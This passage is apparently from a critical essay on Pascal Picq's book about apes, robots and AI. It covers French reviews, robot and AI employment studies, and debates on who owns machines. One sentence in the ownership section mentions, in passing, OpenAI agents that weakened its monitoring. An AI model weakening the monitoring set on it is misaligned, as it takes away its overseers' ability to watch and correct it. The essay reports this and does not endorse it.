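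The comparison is a good one. A program can pass every test by a method that will fail later, and watching its behaviour may not reveal this. De Waal had the same difficulty at Arnhem, where he could see Luit's injuries but not what Nikkie and Yeroen had intended. AI researchers have an advantage over primatologists because they can read and change every number inside a model, but they still cannot say what most of those numbers do.

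The history of psychology gives Picq less support. The animal research that has contributed most to AI belongs to the tradition he criticises. Reinforcement learning, which AlphaGo used to improve by playing against itself, goes back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's finding that animals repeat actions that bring a reward. Behaviourists were also reacting against writers who too readily saw human reasoning in animals, and people make the same mistake with machines. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA mostly turned its users' statements back into questions, yet some users believed that it understood them. A culture that readily credits apes with intelligence might be more easily fooled by a chatbot.

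Picq's evidence for a link between the two attitudes is Japan, which he calls more advanced in ethology, the study of animal behaviour, and readier to accept humanoid robots. Japanese primatologists were pioneers, but one country is not enough to establish a general link. Britain and the Netherlands produced Goodall and de Waal, and humanoid robots are not especially popular in either country.

### Work for robots, *otium* for humans

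After warning against idleness, Picq recommends a life without drudgery. On pp. 280–281 he asks whether robots should do the work while humans enjoy *otium*, the Roman term for free time given to worthwhile activity, and calls this "une utopie raisonnable" (a reasonable utopia). He takes the idea from Brynjolfsson and McAfee, who, in his account, imagine a world where hard physical and mental work has disappeared and everyone receives a comfortable minimum income. He worries that the elites might pull further and further away from everyone else.

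The warning and the utopia are compatible in principle, because *otium* is not idleness. Cicero spent some of his *otium* writing philosophy. But people would still have the machines in their free time, and without a job forcing them to practise, someone who feels like writing a poem could ask a machine for one. Many of the Turkish pupils asked for the answer even though they had marks at stake.

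A bigger problem is that people living on a minimum income depend on whoever pays it, whereas the Romans who enjoyed *otium* owned property and often held office. If the recipients' work is no longer needed, they are in much the same position as citizens of an oil state, and keeping their minds active will not restore their bargaining power.

### German robots and young workers

On pp. 272–273, Picq does not expect work to end. He says France has always preferred exploiting women and other men to trusting robots, while Germany has many more robots and many more jobs. He adds that installing machines is better than moving production abroad. This fits poorly with the utopia, since a country with many robots and plenty of jobs has less need to pay everyone an income.

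Picq had the basic facts right. In 2016 the International Federation of Robotics counted 309 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in Germany and 132 in France, and German unemployment was less than half the French rate. But the two countries differ in many other ways.

Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, made a fairer test by comparing regions within Germany from 1994 to 2014. Robots had no effect on total employment in the regions whose industries used them most. These regions lost manufacturing jobs but gained others in business services. Picq is right that robots did not destroy German employment, but robots also don't explain why Germany had more jobs. Most factory workers stayed with their employers, many of them in new occupations. The manufacturing losses came entirely from factories creating fewer jobs for young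 people entering the labour market.

Brynjolfsson has since found a similar pattern with generative AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), he, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records up to July 2025. In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had stayed stable or grown. The falls were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly automates tasks, and did not appear where it mostly helps people do them, a distinction close to Picq's. Payroll records cannot prove that AI was the cause, and these ones end before today's AI agents appeared.

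If the pattern lasts, a profession could lose its skills without anyone in it becoming lazy. Doctors with 28 years' experience may well recover from three months of relying on a machine, but an occupation that stops hiring beginners will have nobody to replace its experts when they retire.

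## How did French reviewers judge the book, and what has Picq said since?

*Le Monde* covered the book in its management section on 7 July 2017, in an article by Margherita Nasi headlined "Jungle numérique : suivez le singe" (Digital jungle: follow the ape). In the passages that Pièces et main d'œuvre quotes, Nasi asks why anyone should walk in the forest when we must adapt to a digital jungle. She answers, following Picq, that monkeys and apes have found surprising and useful adaptations to the big questions behind today's changes. She ends by saying that life on a planet of robots could even be good news if the wealth is redistributed to fund an income for all. These passages are mostly summary, and even the point about redistribution may be Picq's rather than hers.

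The reviewer for the Revue Politique et Parlementaire was warmer, calling the book scientifically grounded, funny and "captivant et délectable" (captivating and delightful), and offered no criticism. The review gives no example of the science, and its praise is hard to reconcile with a prediction that every monkey will be gone from the wild by 2050. It also includes a remark by Picq that helps explain why he wrote the book. Picq says that for the first time since the Enlightenment everything is changing "sans vision de progrès" (without a vision of progress), and that no ideology can resist the return of fundamentalism.

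Three reviews are far too few to show what the French press thought of the book. The two friendly ones barely test Picq's argument, so the hostile one is the most useful of the three, despite its rude tone.

### The attack from Grenoble

The collective Pièces et main d'œuvre published its review on 5 September 2017. The writers admit they are angry about the time and money they wasted on the book. They call Picq an old male strutting about his academic territory and a "paléochnoque" (roughly, a palaeo-fogey), count 42 places where he mentions himself, and liken his advice to a sarcastic saying about rape. They end by telling him to stick to the Palaeolithic.

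The review ends by advertising the group's own book, *Manifeste des Chimpanzés du futur contre le transhumanisme*, which the publisher Le Seuil had turned down. The review's arguments may still be right, but the group's interest in promoting its book may explain why the writers class Picq with transhumanists such as Ray Kurzweil, although he later rejected transhumanism.

The reviewers wrongly accuse Picq of lacking empathy with the animals he studies, on the grounds that he opens by announcing the disappearance of the great apes without any sign of regret. Picq campaigns for those animals. Hominides quotes him as saying that great apes suffer and have feelings as people do, and reports that he wants laboratories to replace experiments on primates with biochemistry, computer models and medical imaging. On p. 322, in a passage the reviewers quote, he says that the apes' disappearance matters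 much more than it seems.

Their complaint about the book's structure is fairer. They say the part on robots has no connection with the two parts on apes. Picq does state one, that people who cannot understand apes will be helpless before machines. But his argument that people will hand over power comes from Boulle and La Boétie and doesn't depend on the chimpanzees. He could have used the chimpanzees better. Old Yeroen kept his influence at Arnhem only while Nikkie needed his help, and people whose work nobody needs may end up as Yeroen did when Nikkie walked away.

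### Evolution and adaptation

Picq writes on p. 10 that a new phase of human evolution has just begun. The reviewers object that nothing about this phase is natural, since scientists, engineers, managers and entrepreneurs are building the machines. They argue that calling the result "evolution" makes these people's decisions look like natural events. They count about forty uses of "evolution" and related words, such as "change" and "innovation", in the last part of the book and the conclusion.

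Picq gives a partial answer on p. 305, where he says that humans are more than ever the actors in these upheavals, often without being aware of it and without feeling responsible to future generations. He therefore doesn't think the machines evolved by themselves. But his "we" includes both the engineer who designs an automatic till and the cashier who loses a job to it.

The objection applies most strongly to p. 312, where Picq compares inventors and entrepreneurs with variation and selection in biology. He says new traits arise without any plan and change the environment if they are selected. This is a reasonable account of why some products survive and others disappear, but it doesn't explain well where products come from. A company that builds a warehouse robot has a budget and, unlike a mutation, a purpose. It usually also has a good idea of whose work the robot will do. Picq also credits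 Joseph Schumpeter with being the first to speak of evolutionary economics, in 1912. But the American economist Thorstein Veblen had asked in 1898 why economics was not an evolutionary science, and Schumpeter was wary of borrowing from Darwin.

Picq moves from evolution to advice. On whether people should be anxious or delighted about the changes, he writes, "Ni l'un ni l'autre. Il faut nous adapter" (Neither. We must adapt) (p. 314). The reviewers think "adaptation" is a polite word for submission, and compare it to a wreck drifting with the current.

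This criticism is too harsh, since Picq does warn against passivity, but it is partly right. On p. 239 he writes of a connected, globalised society "qui s'impose à nous" (which imposes itself on us), a description that leaves no room for refusing some of the machines. Picq borrows La Boétie's diagnosis of servitude but leaves out his remedy, which was to stop serving. His critics follow La Boétie more closely on this point.

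The reviewers make their best argument by joking that if monkeys and apes have found such surprising adaptations, dying out must be one of them. Apes adapted to their forests over millions of years, but this doesn't help them when people clear the forests for towns and plantations. The reviewers think technology is now destroying the human environment in the same way. Even if they are wrong about technology, the apes' recent history is a problem for *Le Monde*'s lesson to managers, because it suggests that being well adapted is little protection against someone who controls the place where you live.

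### Who owns the machines?

The reviewers' main objection is that Picq misidentifies the opponent. They argue that people are struggling against the financiers, designers and operators who use machines to get what they want, not against the machines themselves. They often point out that the Greek word *mekhanê* meant both "machine" and "means". In *Entretien avec Le Comptoir* (2018), an interview with an online magazine, the group Pièces et main d'œuvre says that people who want power have accumulated cattle, land, weapons and money in turn, and now accumulate machines.

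They say that Picq's book ignores all this, which is unfair, since he worries about the elites pulling away and cites two films about it (pp. 280–281). In Neill Blomkamp's *Elysium*, the rich have left a ruined Earth for a space station. In Andrew Niccol's *Time Out* (released in English as *In Time*), time is the currency, so the rich can live for ever while the poor die when theirs runs out. Picq says it is high time to take such questions very seriously, but he then recommends his utopia of *otium* without saying who would own the robots.

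Pièces et main d'œuvre expects that people whose labour has become superfluous will get a minimum income only while they are numerous, concentrated and energetic enough to cause trouble. This is a better analysis of a universal income than Picq's, because the reviewers ask why the people who pay for it would keep paying. It also comes close to what Kulveit and colleagues argued more than seven years later about states that no longer need their citizens. The reviewers then spoil it by imagining that the owners will keep a few of the poor as gladiators and organ reserves.

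They don't think public ownership would help either. They argue that complex and dangerous machinery needs experts and a chain of command, and that a general assembly could no more run the internet than the railways. They want to destroy the means of production before these destroy people. But railways are a poor example for them, because people who don't operate a machine can still have a say in what it is for. Engineers run the trains, but elected governments can decide which lines to subsidise and what safety rules the engineers must follow.

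The group is also inconsistent about machines. It insists that they are only tools in the hands of their masters, but elsewhere in the review it sees no reason why sufficiently intelligent and autonomous machines would care whether humanity survived. If that is right, such machines are a problem for their masters too, as OpenAI found with the agents that weakened its monitoring. Asking who owns the machines improves on Picq's account of lazy users, but it leaves out machines that their owners fail to control.

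### The Singer passage

On p. 319, Picq is delighted to have discovered *Une gauche darwinienne*, the French translation of a short book by Peter Singer. He introduces Singer as an American author, a biologist and a professor at Harvard, but Singer is an Australian philosopher who taught at Princeton. The reviewers correct the nationality but miss the other two mistakes.

Picq knows that Singer wants to extend basic human rights to great apes, but getting Singer's profession wrong matters because it gives a political argument the authority of biology. As the reviewers explain, Singer carefully separates facts from values. He thinks the left should accept that evolution has shaped human nature and that people will compete for status under any economic system. It does not follow that competition is good, and Singer wants societies to encourage cooperation, for instance by giving prestige to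 blood donors. Picq needed the same distinction on p. 314, where he goes straight from the fact that the world is changing to the instruction to adapt.

Picq uses Singer to introduce his own claim that liberalism belongs to the left. He traces liberalism to the Lunar Society, a circle of friends around Birmingham in the later eighteenth century. He calls the society the foundation of the Whigs, though they had existed since about 1680. He also places Birmingham in the north-west of England rather than the Midlands, and the passage as quoted calls the chemist Joseph Priestley "John".

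His choice of heroes is more revealing than these slips. Josiah Wedgwood owned a pottery, and Matthew Boulton and James Watt manufactured steam engines. Picq praises some of the circle for fighting slavery. Wedgwood did, but Boulton and Watt's firm sold engines to Caribbean plantations that used slaves. Pièces et main d'œuvre mocks the liberty Picq admires as that of free foxes in a free henhouse, but doesn't mention that several of the men he chose as founders of a better society owned the machines.

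### "Chimpanzees of the future"

The reviewers also fault Picq for leaving out a remark about apes by Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics who had experimented on himself. According to Scientific American, Warwick had a radio transmitter put under the skin of his arm in 1998, and for nine days doors opened and lights came on for him in his department at the University of Reading. In 2002 he had electrodes implanted in the nerves of his forearm and used them to control a distant robot hand.

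On 12 May that year, the newspaper *Libération* quoted Warwick as saying that people who chose to remain human would be at a serious disadvantage: "Ils constitueront une sous-espèce et formeront les chimpanzés du futur" (They will be a subspecies, the chimpanzees of the future). Pièces et main d'œuvre describes these people as refusing implants in the 2017 review and as refusing to "augment" themselves in the 2018 interview. Either way, Warwick meant using technology to change one's own body or mind.

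His critics adopted the insult as a name for themselves. It appears in the manifesto and in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Contre le transhumanisme et sa propagande, à Bordeaux comme ailleurs* (2017), a leaflet against a university conference that November. The group uses "chimpanzee of the future" to mean someone who refuses to become part machine.

Picq then used the phrase himself in the title of *L'Intelligence artificielle et les chimpanzés du futur* (2019). He may have got it from his attackers, though there is no evidence that he did. When Dassault Systèmes asked him about it for its 2018 corporate report, he attributed it to an unnamed pioneer of robotics and said of him, "I don't think he really understands how intelligent chimpanzees are."

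Picq's reply is good and typical of him, since he defends the chimpanzees before he defends the people. But he also changed Warwick's claim. In Picq's version, the chimpanzees of the future are people who refuse AI, and he leaves out implants. This suits him, because he rejects technological enhancement of the body but wants people to work with intelligent machines. It also does not answer Pièces et main d'œuvre, which rejects both.

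### Coevolution with machines

The interview's main addition to the 2017 book is an account of coevolution. Picq distinguishes this from co-adaptation, in which two species come to depend on each other, as when an orchid's tube and a butterfly's proboscis both grow longer. He reserves "coevolution" for longer chains, where a change in one species affects many others. Biologists normally call the orchid and butterfly example coevolution too, so the distinction is largely his own.

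He then identifies three coevolutions. One links all living things, including humans and the microbes in their bodies. Another links humans with their inventions. Dairy farming is a standard example, since genes that let adults digest milk became common in populations that kept cattle. Picq thinks a third is about to begin, and offers it as an alternative to transhumanism. His main example is One Health, which combines human and veterinary medicine to deal with diseases that could cause pandemics. This is a sensible programme, but it has little to do with living alongside intelligent machines.

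Picq says that people will bring about an "anthropological age of intelligence" if they "co-evolve intelligently" with machines and with animal intelligence. His prediction depends mostly on the word "intelligently", because coevolution does not have to be good for both sides. Parasites coevolve with their hosts, and cheetahs with gazelles. Companies also choose which AI systems to build and keep, largely by what sells, whereas no orchid chose its butterfly. The objection about owners therefore applies to coevolution as much as to evolution.

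Picq had become less critical in one respect. In the 2017 book, the "Darwinian digital space" increasingly escapes human control. In the software company's report, he uses the same phrase just after saying that platforms and connected objects are driving businesses into new entrepreneurial ecosystems, and he does not mention a loss of control there.

Picq returns to this worry in *L'IA et le nouvel âge des intelligences*, a lecture on Nantes University's website. The recording is undated, but it is probably later than the Dassault Systèmes source, because the university calls him a former researcher at the Collège de France, while Dassault Systèmes lists him as an associate professor there. The lecture's summary describes the human brain as above all a social brain, made for exchanges with other intelligences, and raises the question of what happens to it when people submit to networks and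 "algorithmes de l'attention" (algorithms that compete for attention).

This is close to the online servitude that Ménissier describes, and more plausible than the kind in Boulle's novel, since people already spend hours a day on their phones. It also brings Picq's view closer to that of his critics, because companies design those algorithms and profit from them. But the summary proposes an "anthropology of intelligences", human and non-human, and does not mention the companies.

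CERN's *Découvrez les intervenants* (2024), which introduces the speakers at a 19 November event, says that Picq studies technologies from the mastery of fire to the "maîtrise très incertaine" (very uncertain mastery) of artificial intelligences. This is gloomier than his view in the corporate report, where he looked forward to an age of intelligence, but a phrase in a speaker's biography is weak evidence that he changed his mind. AI was no longer his main subject in any case. After two books that compared male presidents with male chimpanzees, he had turned to women in evolution with *Et l'évolution créa la femme* (2020), and the CERN note describes his latest work as an account of evolution from the side of women.
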